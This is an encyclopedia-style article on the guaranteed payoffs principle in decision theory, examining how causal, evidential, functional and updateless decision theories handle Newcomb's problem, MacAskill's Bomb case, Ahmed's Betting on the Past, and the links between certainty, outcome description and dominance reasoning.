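# The guaranteed payoffs principle in decision theory

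## What the principle says and where it was stated

The guaranteed payoffs principle is the rule of rational choice that an agent who is certain of the outcome of each available act should choose the act with the best outcome. Suppose a woman may keep one of two open envelopes, one holding $20 and the other $50. She has looked into both, she cares only about the money, and her choice affects nothing else. According to the principle, she should take the $50. The philosopher William MacAskill named the rule in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), where he argued that functional decision theory, a newer rival to the standard theories of rational choice, breaks it. Some people defend the theory anyway because of problems in which somebody has predicted the agent's choice before she makes it.

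In decision theory, an *act* is an option open to the agent, here taking one envelope or the other. A *state* is a way the world might be that, together with an act, determines the outcome. Here the state is which sum is in which envelope. Acts have no causal influence on states unless otherwise stated. An *outcome* is the result of an act in a state, described in every respect the agent cares about. Its *utility* is a number that measures how good it is by the agent's own standards. A *credence* is a degree of belief that obeys the rules of probability, from 0 to 1, where 1 is certainty.

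Write K for a state, P(K) for the agent's credence in it, and u(a, K) for the utility of performing act a when K obtains. The principle is then:

If P(K) = 1, choose an act a that maximises u(a, K).

The left envelope contains $20 and the right contains $50. If utility is measured in dollars, u(left, K) = 20 and u(right, K) = 50, so the agent should take the right envelope. If two acts tie for the highest utility, she may take either. Only utilities in the actual state matter, so what the left envelope would have been worth if someone had filled it differently is irrelevant.

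Matters change if the envelopes are less open. Say the left one still shows its $20, while the right one is sealed and the agent gives credence 0.5 to its holding $50 and 0.5 to its holding nothing. No act is now best for certain. The usual advice is to maximise *expected utility*, the average of an act's utilities across the states, weighted by credence:

expected utility of a = Σ P(K) · u(a, K), summed over all states K.

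If an agent's utility equals the dollars it receives, the left envelope has an expected utility of 20 and the right one has 0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × 0 = 25, so the agent takes the gamble.

The distinction between the two kinds of choice is standard in textbooks. Luce and Raiffa (1957), in *Games and Decisions*, sorted decisions into those under certainty, risk and uncertainty. Under certainty, each act leads invariably to an outcome the agent knows. Under risk, an act may lead to any of several outcomes whose probabilities she knows, as with the sealed envelope. Under uncertainty in their narrow sense, she doesn't know the probabilities, or they have no meaning. They regarded certainty as a degenerate case of risk, in which every probability is 0 or 1. The book was widely influential, and in *This Week's Citation Classic*, a retrospective note, one of the two called it "the basic primer in the subject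 for at least two decades". MacAskill's principle is the obvious rule for decisions under certainty, and his contribution was to use it as a test for decision theories.

### Four decision theories

The dispute involves four theories. All are based on maximising expected utility, but they differ on how an agent should revise her credences when she considers an act as if she were going to perform it, a step decision theorists call *supposition*.

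*Causal decision theory* (CDT) is the view that an agent should choose the act with the best expected effects, holding fixed whatever the act does not cause. Joyce (2009), in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, adds that this holds even when the act is a sign of a bad outcome it does not cause. On *evidential decision theory* (EDT), what an act is a sign of also matters. The agent should choose the act with the highest expected utility conditional on its being performed, which is the act she would be gladdest to learn she had performed.

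Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) proposed *functional decision theory* (FDT) in a paper of the same name. They treat an agent's way of deciding as a mathematical function that takes beliefs and goals as input and returns an act. Under FDT, the agent should choose as if she were setting that function's output everywhere it is computed, including in the head or computer of someone who models her. They compare this to two accurate calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both computing 6288 + 1048. Neither affects the other, but it would be strange to imagine one showing a different answer while the other still showed 7336.

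*Updateless decision theory* (UDT) goes back to Wei Dai's post *Towards a New Decision Theory*, which did not yet use the name. The *Timeline of decision theory* dates the post to 13 August 2009. A UDT agent evaluates *policies*, rules that assign an act to each situation she might observe. According to LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory*, the best agent is the one whose policy is best by her prior beliefs, the credences she held before observing anything. She follows that policy even after she learns which situation she is in.

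When the envelopes are open, the agent takes the $50 under all four theories. The theories differ when something correlates with her choice without being caused by it. The standard way to construct such a case is to include a predictor.

### Newcomb's problem, with closed and open boxes

Nozick (1969) introduced philosophers to the original problem of this kind in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*. In the version Yudkowsky and Soares use, an agent faces two boxes. Box A is transparent and contains $1,000. Box B is opaque and contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. A predictor with a record of 99% accuracy put the million in B if and only if she expected the agent to leave A behind. She has since left, and the contents of B will not change. The agent may take both boxes ("two-boxing") or B alone ("one-boxing").

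An EDT agent treats her own choice as evidence about the prediction. Given that she one-boxes, B is 99% likely to be full, for an expected $990,000. Given that she two-boxes, B is 1% likely to be full, for an expected 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. She therefore takes one box. A CDT agent reasons that B is already full or empty and that nothing she does now can change it. Taking both boxes adds $1,000 however likely she thinks B is to be full, so she takes both. An FDT agent calculates the same expected payoffs as the EDT agent and also takes one box, but for a different reason. She supposes that her decision function gives a certain output. A good predictor has in effect worked out that same function, so the prediction varies with the output.

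The guaranteed payoffs principle does not apply here, because B is closed and the agent doesn't know which state she is in. It starts to apply when the opaque box is replaced with a glass one. This version is the *transparent Newcomb problem*, which Yudkowsky and Soares credit to Gary Drescher's 2006 work. Box A still holds $1,000. The predictor puts $1,000,000 in B if and only if she expected the agent to take B alone *upon seeing that both boxes are full*. The agent sees the contents before choosing.

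| What the agent sees in B | Takes both boxes | Takes B alone |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Nothing | $1,000 | $0 |

Suppose she finds B full. She is certain of the state, so she can read the utility of each act off the first row. Under the principle, she should therefore take both boxes and leave with $1,001,000. CDT and EDT agents both do this. The CDT agent reasons as before, but the EDT agent changes her answer because her choice no longer gives her evidence about the contents of a box she can see into.

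An FDT agent takes only B and leaves the visible $1,000. When she considers what would happen if her decision function returned "both" in response to a full box, she imagines that the predictor foresaw this response and so probably left B empty. A UDT agent also leaves the $1,000, because she judges policies from the standpoint she had before seeing anything, and the policy of taking only B when it is full makes a full box likely. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that most people regard two-boxing as the rational choice here, but they defend one-boxing even for an agent who "knows for sure that box B is full".

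### MacAskill's objection

A year before MacAskill's post, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz made much the same complaint without formulating a principle. He had refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal and then published his criticisms in a blog post, *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018). He held that the rational choice with transparent boxes is to take both, because the agent is then guaranteed $1,000 more than if she takes one. He found it hard to accept that an FDT agent can see the million in front of her and still treat the sight of it as "irrelevant". He also argued that someone who can escape ruin from blackmail with a single payment of $1 should pay, even if people known to refuse would seldom receive the threat. But he granted that disagreement about cases is not much of an objection, since neither side could prove its verdict from neutral premises.

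MacAskill's principle is a candidate for such a premise. He described his post as a quick attempt to understand why many people in the online rationality community took FDT seriously while academic decision theorists did not, and he apologised for its being sloppier than a philosophy paper. The principle appears in the third section under the name Guaranteed Payoffs. It applies under conditions of certainty, when the agent has "no uncertainty about what state of nature she is in" and none about the utility that each act would yield. She then "should choose the action that maximises utility".

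MacAskill doesn't derive the principle from anything more basic, but he says that when there is no uncertainty, nobody needs expected utility theory of any kind to work out what to do. CDT and EDT disagree about which expectations matter, so a rule that could be settled without computing any expectation would favour neither. He therefore calls the principle "a constraint on any plausible decision theory", a condition that a theory must meet before its other merits are considered. This leaves open whether a defender of FDT has reason to accept it as such a constraint.

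To show that FDT fails the condition, he built a case called Bomb, with higher stakes than Newcomb's. An agent faces two open boxes and must take one. Left contains a live bomb, which will certainly burn her slowly to death if she takes that box. Right is empty, and taking it costs her $100. A predictor, now long dead, simulated the agent to find out which box she would take. If the predictor expected her to take Left, she put nothing in it; if she expected her to take Right, she put a bomb in Left. The predictor left a note explaining that she had expected Right and so had put the bomb in Left. The predictor's failure rate is one in a trillion trillion. The agent is the last person in the universe, with a happy life ahead of her, and knows that no one will ever predict her actions again, so she has no reason to build a reputation or prepare for a later test.

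CDT and EDT agents take Right because they can see the bomb and would rather lose $100 than burn. An FDT agent takes Left because if her decision function returned "Left", it would also have returned "Left" in the simulation, so the predictor would have planted no bomb and she would have saved $100. UDT also favours Left because it evaluates policies using the prior. A policy of taking Left even when a bomb is visible has a one in a trillion trillion chance of burning the agent, while a policy of taking Right loses $100 almost every time. Both arguments require that the simulated agent also saw a bomb, which MacAskill's description doesn't specify. A reader pointed out in the comments on MacAskill's post that a simulated agent who saw no bomb would take Left, so a real agent who sees one must be facing a rare prediction error, in which case UDT favours Right too. *A Trilemma Regarding Newcomblike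 Problems* removes this ambiguity by having the predictor forecast what the agent would do on learning that Left contains a bomb.

MacAskill thinks FDT's advice to take Left is implausible even without the principle, and worse than anything critics have attributed to CDT or EDT. To argue that FDT also violates Guaranteed Payoffs, he stipulates that the agent is certain of each act's outcome. She then meets both of his requirements, and Right gives her far more utility than Left, but FDT still directs her to take Left. He anticipates the objection that a careful reasoner never gives credence 1 to a claim about the physical world, and briefly replies that one could write a very similar principle for near-certainty.

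The same charge applies in the transparent Newcomb problem. An agent who leaves $1,000 in an open box, with the same certainty as the agent in Bomb, also takes the lower of two known payoffs. The only difference is that the loss is smaller, which makes this a cleaner test in one respect, because horror at burning to death doesn't influence the reader's judgment.

MacAskill considers this the one objection to FDT that cannot be fixed. Several of his other objections concern how to tell whether a predictor is really running the agent's algorithm, or whether there is even a fact of the matter. He allows that "very major work" might produce a version of FDT that overcomes them, but he sees little reason to attempt it because he thinks FDT "in any form" will violate Guaranteed Payoffs.

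## Certain of what: states, outcomes and utilities

MacAskill's principle covers an agent with *state certainty*, who knows which state obtains and what each act yields in it. The woman who has looked into both envelopes has state certainty. But people also say that someone "knows what each option will bring" when she knows something rather different, and the meanings are easy to confuse.

An agent has *conditional certainty* if, for each act a, she is certain of the outcome given that she performs a, so that P(o | a) = 1 for some outcome o. She may still be unsure of the state, because her own choice may be her best evidence about it. An agent has *output certainty* if she knows, for each act, what would follow if her decision function returned it, both in her own head and in any predictor's model of her. FDT agents compare outputs by what would follow from them in this sense.

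When the envelopes are open and nobody has predicted anything, the woman has all three kinds of certainty, and all three support taking the $50. An agent can have one kind without the others when something besides the agent's act depends on the same facts as the act does.

Like MacAskill, Spencer and Wells think that choice is easy for an agent who knows enough. In *Why Take Both Boxes?*, they define the *actual value* of an option as the value of the outcome that would result if the agent chose it. They hold that an agent who knows the actual values of all her options may choose an option if and only if no other option has a higher actual value. Their condition is slightly broader than state certainty. Suppose both envelopes are sealed, and the agent knows that the left holds $20 and the right holds either one $50 note or five $10 notes. She doesn't know the full state, but she knows both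 actual values and should take the one on the right.

Spencer and Wells intend a *non-backtracking* reading of "would result", on which the agent imagines a different act while leaving the past as it was. A backtracking reading lets her reason from the imagined act to its earlier causes, for example that if she left that box behind, somebody must have foreseen it. Many of the problems discussed below come from this difference.

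### An infallible predictor

Suppose the agent in Newcomb's problem, with box B closed, is certain that the predictor is never wrong. She is then certain to get $1,000,000 given that she takes B alone, and $1,000 given that she takes both boxes. If the principle required only this conditional certainty, it would imply that she should take B alone.

A CDT agent still takes both boxes, because by her calculation that is worth $1,000 more whatever her credence that B is full. CDT therefore violates the conditional version of the principle, while EDT satisfies it. MacAskill's version still doesn't apply.

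The CDT agent's comparison gives weight to an outcome that she is certain will not occur, in which she takes both boxes and finds the million. Yudkowsky and Soares object that in a CDT agent's hypotheticals, a predictor known to be perfect "inexplicably" falters just when the agent makes her present decision. Causal decision theorists reply that what will happen differs from what would have happened. A woman who is certain to stay indoors is certain to stay dry, but it doesn't follow that she would have stayed dry if she had gone out in the rain. David Lewis made the two-boxer's case in these terms in *Why Aincha Rich*, writing that whether or not the million is already there, "we have no choice between taking it and leaving it". If he took only one box, he would be $1,000 poorer than he will be after taking both.

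Infallibility probably changes less here than it seems to. *Infallibility in the Newcomb Problem* claims in its abstract that it is irrational to think the predictor's certain correctness makes a difference, and attributes the thought to a well-documented cognitive illusion. The arithmetic gives this some support. For a CDT agent, taking both boxes is better by $1,000 whether the predictor is right 99% of the time or always, and an EDT agent already takes one box at 99%. If each act a has an outcome o with P(o | a) = 1, the act's expected utility conditional on its being performed is the utility of o. The conditional version of the principle is therefore EDT restricted to cases where the evidence is perfect. Similarly, a version based on output certainty is FDT restricted to cases where the predictor's model is perfect. Neither version could serve as a premise that the rival theories share,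 which is what MacAskill wanted his principle to be.

An agent might also be certain of an outcome because she has received news of it from the future. *Decision and foreknowledge* defines foreknowledge as knowledge of future events that is caused by those events. Lewis thought such cases "much more problematic for decision theory than the Newcomb problems", and others have used them to argue for changes to CDT. *Decision and foreknowledge* defends a version of CDT and argues that these cases pose no new threat to it. But a reliable crystal ball that shows a person leaving with $1,000 does not by itself give her state certainty in MacAskill's sense. She knows how things will turn out but may not know what her other options would have brought.

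### Betting on the past

In *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014), the philosopher Arif Ahmed presents a case he calls Betting on the Past. It doesn't require a perfect predictor, which causal decision theorists can dismiss as science fiction. His draft *Causal Decision Theory is false* works through the case in detail.

Suzie believes that she acts freely and that the distant past and the laws of nature together determine everything she does. Billy offers her two bets on a proposition P and won't let her decline both. She accepts Bet 1 by raising her hand and Bet 2 by lowering it. P is the proposition that the state of the world on Christmas Day, 10 million BC, together with the laws of nature, determines that she now lowers her hand.

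| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1: raise hand | win $10 | lose $1 |
| Bet 2: lower hand | win $1 | lose $10 |

If Suzie takes Bet 2, she lowers her hand, so P was true all along and she wins $1. If she takes Bet 1, P was false and she loses $1. She knows this before she moves, so she has conditional certainty about what each bet would pay, and that certainty favours Bet 2.

CDT favours Bet 1. Nothing Suzie does now affects the year 10 million BC, so a CDT agent holds her credence p in P fixed while she compares the bets. Bet 1 is worth 10p − (1 − p) = 11p − 1, and Bet 2 is worth p − 10(1 − p) = 11p − 10. Bet 1 is therefore $9 better for every value of p. Ahmed remarks that a bookmaker could offer these bets repeatedly and take a dollar each time from anyone who raised her hand.

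One objection is that the table contains outcomes that can't happen. Suzie is certain that she won't raise her hand while P is true, so the $10 shouldn't count. Ahmed replies that CDT requires counting it. On Lewis's standard account of what would have happened, the nearest possible world in which Suzie acts otherwise has the same past as ours until just before she acts. A tiny breach of the laws of nature, perhaps one extra neuron firing, then produces the different act. If P is true in the actual world, it is true in that world too, and she wins $10 there. A causal decision theorist who excludes the impossible outcomes gives up the method she uses to defend two-boxing.

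Others would defend CDT by rejecting determinism, or by denying that a determined act is a free choice. Ahmed answers them with a second pair of bets, in which the laws only make things probable. Let Q be a proposition about the distant past that is 80% likely given that Suzie lowers her hand and 20% likely given that she raises it. Raising pays $3 if Q is true and costs $1 if it is false, and lowering pays $1 if Q is true and costs $3 if it is false. CDT again recommends raising, which is $2 better whether or not Q is true. But people who raise their hands lose 20 cents on average, and people who lower them gain 20 cents. The dispute over Suzie's choice therefore doesn't depend on certainty, and the dispute over Newcomb's problem likewise doesn't require an infallible predictor.

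Ahmed reports that everyone he tried the case on preferred Bet 2, including causal decision theorists, who denied that CDT recommends anything else. Schwarz is an exception. In *Fixing the Past and the Laws (EDC, ch.5)*, a blog post on Ahmed's chapter, he suspects that the preference depends largely on the wording. If P says merely that the past *causes* Suzie to lower her hand, she can make P false by raising it, so P is within her control and CDT also recommends Bet 2. If Billy settles the bets by watching her hand, the money depends on her hand and not on the past, so CDT again recommends Bet 2. CDT might recommend raising her hand, but only if P simply describes how things stood long ago and the payment really depends on that. In that version, Schwarz has a weak intuition that she should raise her hand. He thinks the case looks just like Newcomb's problem, with the ancient past in place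 of the prediction.

He is more troubled by a companion case about laws. An agent who wants to affirm truths and deny falsehoods has strong evidence for a deterministic theory of nature. She can raise her hand to affirm the theory or lower it to deny it. According to CDT, it seems, she should deny what she has good reason to believe. *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory* traces such results to the standard treatment of counterfactuals, on which the laws would have been different if the agent had done otherwise. It proposes to repair that treatment and keep CDT. Schwarz leans towards saying there is no fact about what the agent should do in either case.

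Whichever repair is right, Betting on the Past counts against MacAskill's principle only if conditional certainty is enough for the principle to apply. Suzie does not know whether P is true when she starts to deliberate, so she has no state certainty. CDT violates the rule "choose the act that you are certain will turn out best", which sounds so much like MacAskill's principle that a reader could easily accept one because they accept the other.

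Jack Spencer's Guaranteed Principle is also easy to confuse with MacAskill's, because the names are nearly the same. Spencer defends it in *An argument against causal decision theory*, and it ranks whole decisions, not the acts within one. Suppose an agent may enter Room 1 and receive $35, or enter Room 2 and take either an envelope with $40 or one of two closed boxes. If a predictor expected her to take one of the boxes, the other contains $100. If the predictor expected her to take the envelope, each box contains $50. According to Spencer, a rational agent prefers Room 2, since she knows of an option there that is worth more than $35. An agent who knows that she follows CDT prefers Room 1, because she foresees that in Room 2 she would take one of the boxes and almost certainly find it empty. So CDT violates the Guaranteed Principle, but not MacAskill's, because an agent in Room 2 doesn't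 know where the money is.

### Whether anyone is ever certain

Suppose the principle requires state certainty. One might doubt that any sensible person has it. Bayesians, who model belief with credences and learning with conditional probability, are wary of credence 1 in claims about the physical world. If P(K) = 1, then P(K | E) = 1 for any evidence E that the agent thought possible, so nothing she learns can lower it. An agent who is certain that there is a bomb in Left must remain certain even if she finds a film company's stamp on the casing, which suggests that the bomb is a prop. She should also be willing to bet her life that the bomb is there to win a penny.

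MacAskill gives two replies. One is that whether a good Bayesian has credence 1 in such claims depends on what counts as evidence. On the usual rule, an agent who learns E sets her credence in every claim to her earlier credence in it given E. Her new credence in E is P(E | E), or 1, so she is certain of whatever she has learned. If her evidence is that Left contains a bomb, she is certain that it does.

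But perhaps her evidence is only that there *seems* to be a bomb in Left, in which case she could be wrong that there is one. Richard Jeffrey also devised a rule for revising credences when experience makes a claim more probable but not certain, so a Bayesian need not be certain even of what she sees. MacAskill's reply works for the many philosophers who count ordinary facts about boxes as evidence, but not for someone who reserves credence 1 for logical truths.

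His other reply is that a near-certainty version would be enough, but this avoids the issue. Whether CDT and EDT satisfy that version depends on how much doubt remains and what is at stake, and that calculation comes later.

The worry about certainty is especially strong in Bomb because of the numbers MacAskill chose. An agent who has always intended to take Left now sees a bomb there. Hallucinations, hoaxes and misprinted notes are vastly more common than one error in a trillion trillion predictions, so a real person should suspect that somebody has misinformed her about the predictor long before she concludes that she has witnessed the error. MacAskill has to stipulate her certainty because the events in the story would not make her certain. A thought experiment may stipulate this, but a reader who recoils from Left is perhaps imagining someone who has ordinary doubts about the predictor's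 record and none about the bomb.

### Certainty about one's own act

A commenter on MacAskill's draft raised a different difficulty. Someone with full certainty would already be certain what she is about to do and how much utility she will get, so there would be nothing left for a principle of choice to recommend. The philosopher Frank Ramsey, whom Spencer and Wells quote as a forerunner, began from a subject with "certain opinions about all propositions", which would include the proposition that she takes the left envelope.

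MacAskill requires only state certainty, and the state does not include the act. In a deterministic world, however, it is hard to keep the act out of the state, as *Decision-making under determinism* explains. An agent has no causal control over the distant past or the laws of nature, so it seems that she should hold both fixed when she weighs her options. But together they entail what she will do, so she can't hold both fixed and still vary her choice. The principle therefore needs states that leave the choice open, such as "there is a bomb in Left", rather than a complete physical description of the universe.

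Even with modest states, being certain of one's own act can make one certain of the state, with odd results. Suppose Suzie is certain that she will take Bet 1. Then she is certain that P is false, in which case Bet 1 loses $1 and Bet 2 loses $10. MacAskill's principle now applies, and by that principle she should take Bet 1. If she is instead certain that she will take Bet 2, she is certain that P is true. By the principle she should still take Bet 1, which would pay $10, even though she is certain that she won't take it and so won't receive the money.

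In Death in Damascus, an old puzzle that Yudkowsky and Soares adapt, matters are worse. Death tells a woman in Damascus that he is coming for her tomorrow. She can stay, or pay $1,000 to flee to Aleppo. Death has predicted her perfectly and will be wherever she goes. If she values survival at $1,000,000, her payoffs are these:

| | Death goes to Damascus | Death goes to Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| She stays | $0 | $1,000,000 |
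| She flees | $999,000 | −$1,000 |

Yudkowsky and Soares think the answer is obvious. She should stay and save the $1,000 because she will die either way. Conditional certainty supports their answer. But if she is certain that she will stay, she is also certain that Death will be in Damascus, and the principle requires her to flee. If she is certain that she will flee, it requires her to stay. So an agent who does what she is certain she will do violates the principle in this case.

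Some philosophers would say that this puzzle can't arise, because a deliberating agent has no credences about her own choice. Spencer and Wells name Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi among those who hold that deliberation crowds out prediction. One common argument uses bets. If a friend offers an agent a bet at good odds that she will take the left envelope, she can accept the bet and then take the envelope. Her willingness to bet reflects how much she wants the winnings, and doesn't show how likely she thought the act was beforehand. James Joyce, Wlodek Rabinowicz and Alan Hájek have argued that deliberation and prediction can go together, and Spencer and Wells find their arguments convincing. People are often fairly sure, for example, what they will order in a familiar restaurant while they are still reading the menu.

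An EDT agent who is certain of her choice cannot evaluate the alternatives. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) points out that if an agent's model of the world is accurate enough, it gives probability zero to any act she won't perform. P(o | a) is the probability of o and a together divided by the probability of a, so it is undefined for those acts. One remedy is to make the agent slightly unsure what she will do, though this can cause a smaller problem. If the agent is a machine, as in the paper, and her only source of doubt is that cosmic rays might strike her hardware, then given that she performs an unexpected act, she concludes that radiation has damaged her. She may then judge the act by what she would do if she were broken.

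An agent's credence about her act can also shift as she deliberates. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) finds this in another of Ahmed's cases, where an agent takes one box or two and also bets on whether the predictor was right. If she intends to bet that the predictor was wrong and thinks the predictor expected her to take two boxes, taking one box looks better, because she would gain $75 rather than lose $25. But as she leans towards one box, she begins to think the predictor expected that, and taking two looks better. Her credence about the state shifts with her credence about what she will do.

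The principle can avoid these problems by requiring that the agent's certainty about the state rest on evidence she has independently of any forecast of her own choice. Seeing inside an open box provides such evidence, but Suzie's knowledge of P, when she has it, does not. If Spohn and Levi are right that no deliberating agent has such forecasts, the restriction makes no difference. If they are wrong, the principle would be impossible to follow in Death in Damascus without the restriction.

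If the boxes are open, a woman who sees the million in box B and is certain that the predictor is infallible can infer that she will leave the $1,000 behind. She has learned about her act from the state, and taking both boxes would contradict something she is certain of. The commenter on MacAskill's draft noticed this too. A case like Bomb needs either a predictor who sometimes errs, so that there was some uncertainty beforehand, or an agent who considers a logically impossible choice. The failure rate in MacAskill's story is tiny, but without it the agent could not coherently consider taking Left.

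### What counts as a worse outcome

One half of the principle's condition concerns certainty, and the other concerns utility. An outcome includes everything the agent cares about, so no one can say that she has chosen the worse of two outcomes without knowing how to describe them.

If the outcomes are sums of money, the agent who sees the million in B and leaves the $1,000 in A has chosen $1,000,000 over $1,001,000 and broken the principle. But suppose she resolved yesterday to take only B, and she cares about keeping her resolutions. Her options are then $1,000,000 with the resolution kept or $1,001,000 with it broken. If keeping it is worth more than $1,000 to her, taking only B is the best act in the state she sees, and she has obeyed the principle.

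The economist Mark Machina gave a well-known example of this kind in 1989. A mother has one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind which gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than hand it to either. She tosses, and Abigail wins. Benjamin reminds his mother that she prefers tossing a coin to giving Abigail the treat, and demands another toss. She tells him that he has had his chance.

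Once the coin has landed in Abigail's favor, the mother can give the treat to her or to Benjamin. If an outcome includes only which child has the treat, the two options are equally good, and the principle allows her to give it to Benjamin. If an outcome also includes whether the child won the treat fairly, giving it to Benjamin is worse, and the principle forbids it. Most people would accept the fuller description, because it is reasonable for a mother to care about fairness.

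It is harder to say how fully outcomes should be described. John Broome's *Weighing Goods* (1991) discusses this question using the example of a man called Maurice. Maurice prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering, which frightens him, and prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, because sightseeing bores him. Yet he prefers mountaineering to staying at home. These preferences are circular, which seems irrational. Maurice explains that staying at home is cowardly if he has turned down mountaineering but not if he has turned down Rome, so they are two different outcomes and his preferences are not circular. He may have a point, but anyone with circular preferences could say something similar. If any difference between situations can make a new outcome, no preferences are circular, and the rule against circular preferences rules nothing out.

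Broome's answer was to count two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. By this test, the mother's toss makes a difference. Keeping a resolution may well make a difference for someone who values constancy for its own sake, but the cases in dispute exclude such people. The agent in Newcomb's problem cares only about money, and the agent in Bomb is alone in the universe, with nobody to keep faith with. An FDT agent who cares only about money still leaves the $1,000, and one who dreads fire above all else still takes Left. Redescribing the outcomes can explain why some sensible people only seem to break the principle, but it can't make FDT consistent with the principle, because FDT's advice doesn't depend on the agent having these extra concerns.

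Schwarz turns the same idea into a rival to FDT. He grants that some agents would do better if they refused blackmail and cooperated with their copies, and that evolution might be expected to favour such agents. But he argues that a designer who wants such agents can change what they care about and keep CDT as their decision theory. His example is a prisoner's dilemma in which a woman and her clone each serve five years if both confess and one year if both stay silent. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other serves ten. A selfish CDT agent confesses. Suppose instead that the woman minds her clone's years in prison as much as her own. If the clone stays silent, the two serve a total of two years if she also stays silent and ten if she confesses. If the clone confesses, the total is ten either way. Silence is therefore never worse and sometimes much better, so a CDT agent who cares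 equally about both chooses it. Likewise, a CDT agent proud enough to prefer ruin to paying a blackmailer would refuse to pay.

None of this conflicts with MacAskill's principle. The proud man knows the outcome of each act, and refuses because he prefers the outcome of refusing. An FDT agent also refuses, but he may much prefer the outcome of paying. Someone who saw only the refusals couldn't tell the two men apart. Schwarz admits that his agents would still take both boxes in the transparent-box case, where caring about others doesn't help. He thinks this hardly matters, because such situations practically never arise in a world like ours. His proposal therefore offers most of the practical benefit that people claim for FDT without violating the principle, but it won't satisfy someone who thinks that a purely selfish agent should leave the $1,000.

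The comparison between the two men assumes that the FDT agent's preferences are more than what he does in this one case. Some economists prefer to define utility by choice, so that saying an agent gives one outcome more utility than another means only that she chooses it. If utility were defined by each choice separately, nobody could break the principle, and FDT would satisfy it as easily as CDT does. An agent who left the $1,000 would show that she gave more utility to leaving it, and an agent who reached for the bomb would show that she gave more utility to burning.

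The principle therefore has content only if an agent's utilities can be identified independently of the choice it judges. Her other choices can help identify them. If she takes the $1,000 when the same two open boxes are offered without a predictor, and nothing else she does suggests a taste for leaving money behind, her refusal in the predictor's case is hard to explain as a preference about outcomes. MacAskill's examples specify the utilities more directly, by stipulation.

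UDT also raises the question of whose outcome the utilities describe. The principle concerns the payoff the agent will get, and a selfish person measures that by what happens to *her*. Wei Dai's UDT assigns utility to whole possible histories of the world, which don't mark any person in them as the agent. This matters for the version of Bomb in which the predictor ran a simulation that also saw a bomb. The woman who sees a bomb can't then be sure that she is the real person. If she is selfish, she may reason that her choice makes no difference to her if she is the simulation, which will end as soon as she chooses, and that Left will burn her if she is real, so she has no reason to take Left. A UDT agent can't reason like this, because its utility function can't give one copy more weight than another with the same experiences. It takes Left for the sake of the history as a whole, in effect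 out of concern for its copies.

Because she is unsure who she is, she also lacks state certainty, since whether she is real partly determines her outcome. If the predictor in Bomb instead relied on a theory of the agent's character and never simulated anybody, the woman would know that she is real, but under UDT she should still take Left.

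## How it relates to dominance and the sure-thing principle

An agent who is certain of the state compares her acts in that state and ignores the other states. Sometimes she can decide just as easily without being certain. Suppose somebody tosses a coin before filling and sealing the woman's two envelopes. On heads he puts $50 in the left envelope and $20 in the right, and on tails he puts $30 in the left and $10 in the right. She knows all this but not how the coin landed. The left envelope is worth more either way, so she should take it.

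Decision theorists call this *dominance* reasoning. Let K₁, …, Kₙ be states of which exactly one obtains, each compatible with every act. Act a dominates act b if

u(a, Kᵢ) > u(b, Kᵢ) for every i from 1 to n.

Under the dominance rule, an agent should not choose an act that another act dominates. She needs no probabilities to follow it, since the left envelope would still be worth more if the coin were biased.

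### Why states must be independent of acts

The rule is false without some restriction, as people on both sides of Newcomb's problem agree. Spencer and Wells show why with a case adapted from Joyce. A moviegoer parks her car, and an extortionist tells her that he will leave her windshield intact if she pays him $10 and smash it if she doesn't. She has every reason to believe him, and a new windshield costs $1,000.

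| | Windshield broken | Windshield intact |
|---|---|---|
| She pays | −$1,010 | −$10 |
| She refuses | −$1,000 | $0 |

Refusing is $10 better in each column, so it dominates paying. But a moviegoer who refuses loses $1,000, and one who pays loses $10.

The mistake is comparing the acts column by column. Suppose she refuses and comes back to broken glass. The table gives −$1,010 for paying when the windshield is broken, but if she had paid, the windshield would have been intact and she would have lost only $10. A comparison within a column doesn't show what she would gain by acting differently unless the state would have stayed the same.

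A state K is *causally independent* of the acts if the agent knows that nothing she can do influences whether it obtains. It is *evidentially independent* if none of her acts is evidence about it, so that P(K | a) = P(K) for every act a. The coin toss is independent of the woman's choice in both senses, while the state of the windshield depends on the moviegoer's choice in both. In Newcomb's problem, the contents of box B are causally but not evidentially independent of the agent's choice.

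CDT and EDT therefore each have their own version of the rule. When the states are causally independent of the acts, a CDT agent calculates the expected utility of a as Σ P(Kᵢ) · u(a, Kᵢ). An EDT agent calculates it as Σ P(Kᵢ | a) · u(a, Kᵢ). If a dominates b and the states have the same weights in the sums for a and b, then a has the higher expected utility. In CDT, the weights are the same for every act as long as the states are causally independent of the acts, but in EDT they are the same only if the states are evidentially independent of the acts.

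*The Logic of Dominance Reasoning* (2006) reaches a related result by examining the conditionals in dominance arguments. The moviegoer's premises have the form "if the windshield is broken, I do better if I refuse than if I pay". If these are indicative conditionals, about what she should believe on learning whether she pays, the argument needs independence as an extra assumption. If they are subjunctive conditionals, about what would happen, the argument needs only true premises, and independence matters mainly as a reason to believe them. The moviegoer lacks that reason, because if she refuses and finds the glass broken, she did not do better than she would have done by paying.

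### Certainty as dominance with one state

A state is *live* if the agent gives it a credence above 0. The guaranteed payoffs principle is dominance for an agent with a single live state. If K is her only live state and u(a, K) > u(b, K), then a is better than b in every live state, and she should not choose b.

Certainty about K also guarantees evidential independence. If P(K) = 1, then P(K | a) = 1 for every act a with nonzero credence, so no such act can be evidence against K. Causal independence does not follow from the probability rules in the same way. A moviegoer who is certain that she will refuse to pay $10 to save her windshield is also certain that it will be broken, yet she ought to pay. But decision theorists use "state of nature" for something outside the agent's influence, and she could save the windshield by paying. The wording in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*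 also requires her to be certain what each act would yield, and she knows that paying would cost her only $10.

Causal and evidential decision theorists can therefore accept the principle without settling which kind of independence matters. The principle is weaker than either version of dominance, so a person could reject dominance and still accept the principle, as Spencer and Wells do. They defend taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but they reject dominance even for causally independent states because of a case they call the Semi-Frustrater.

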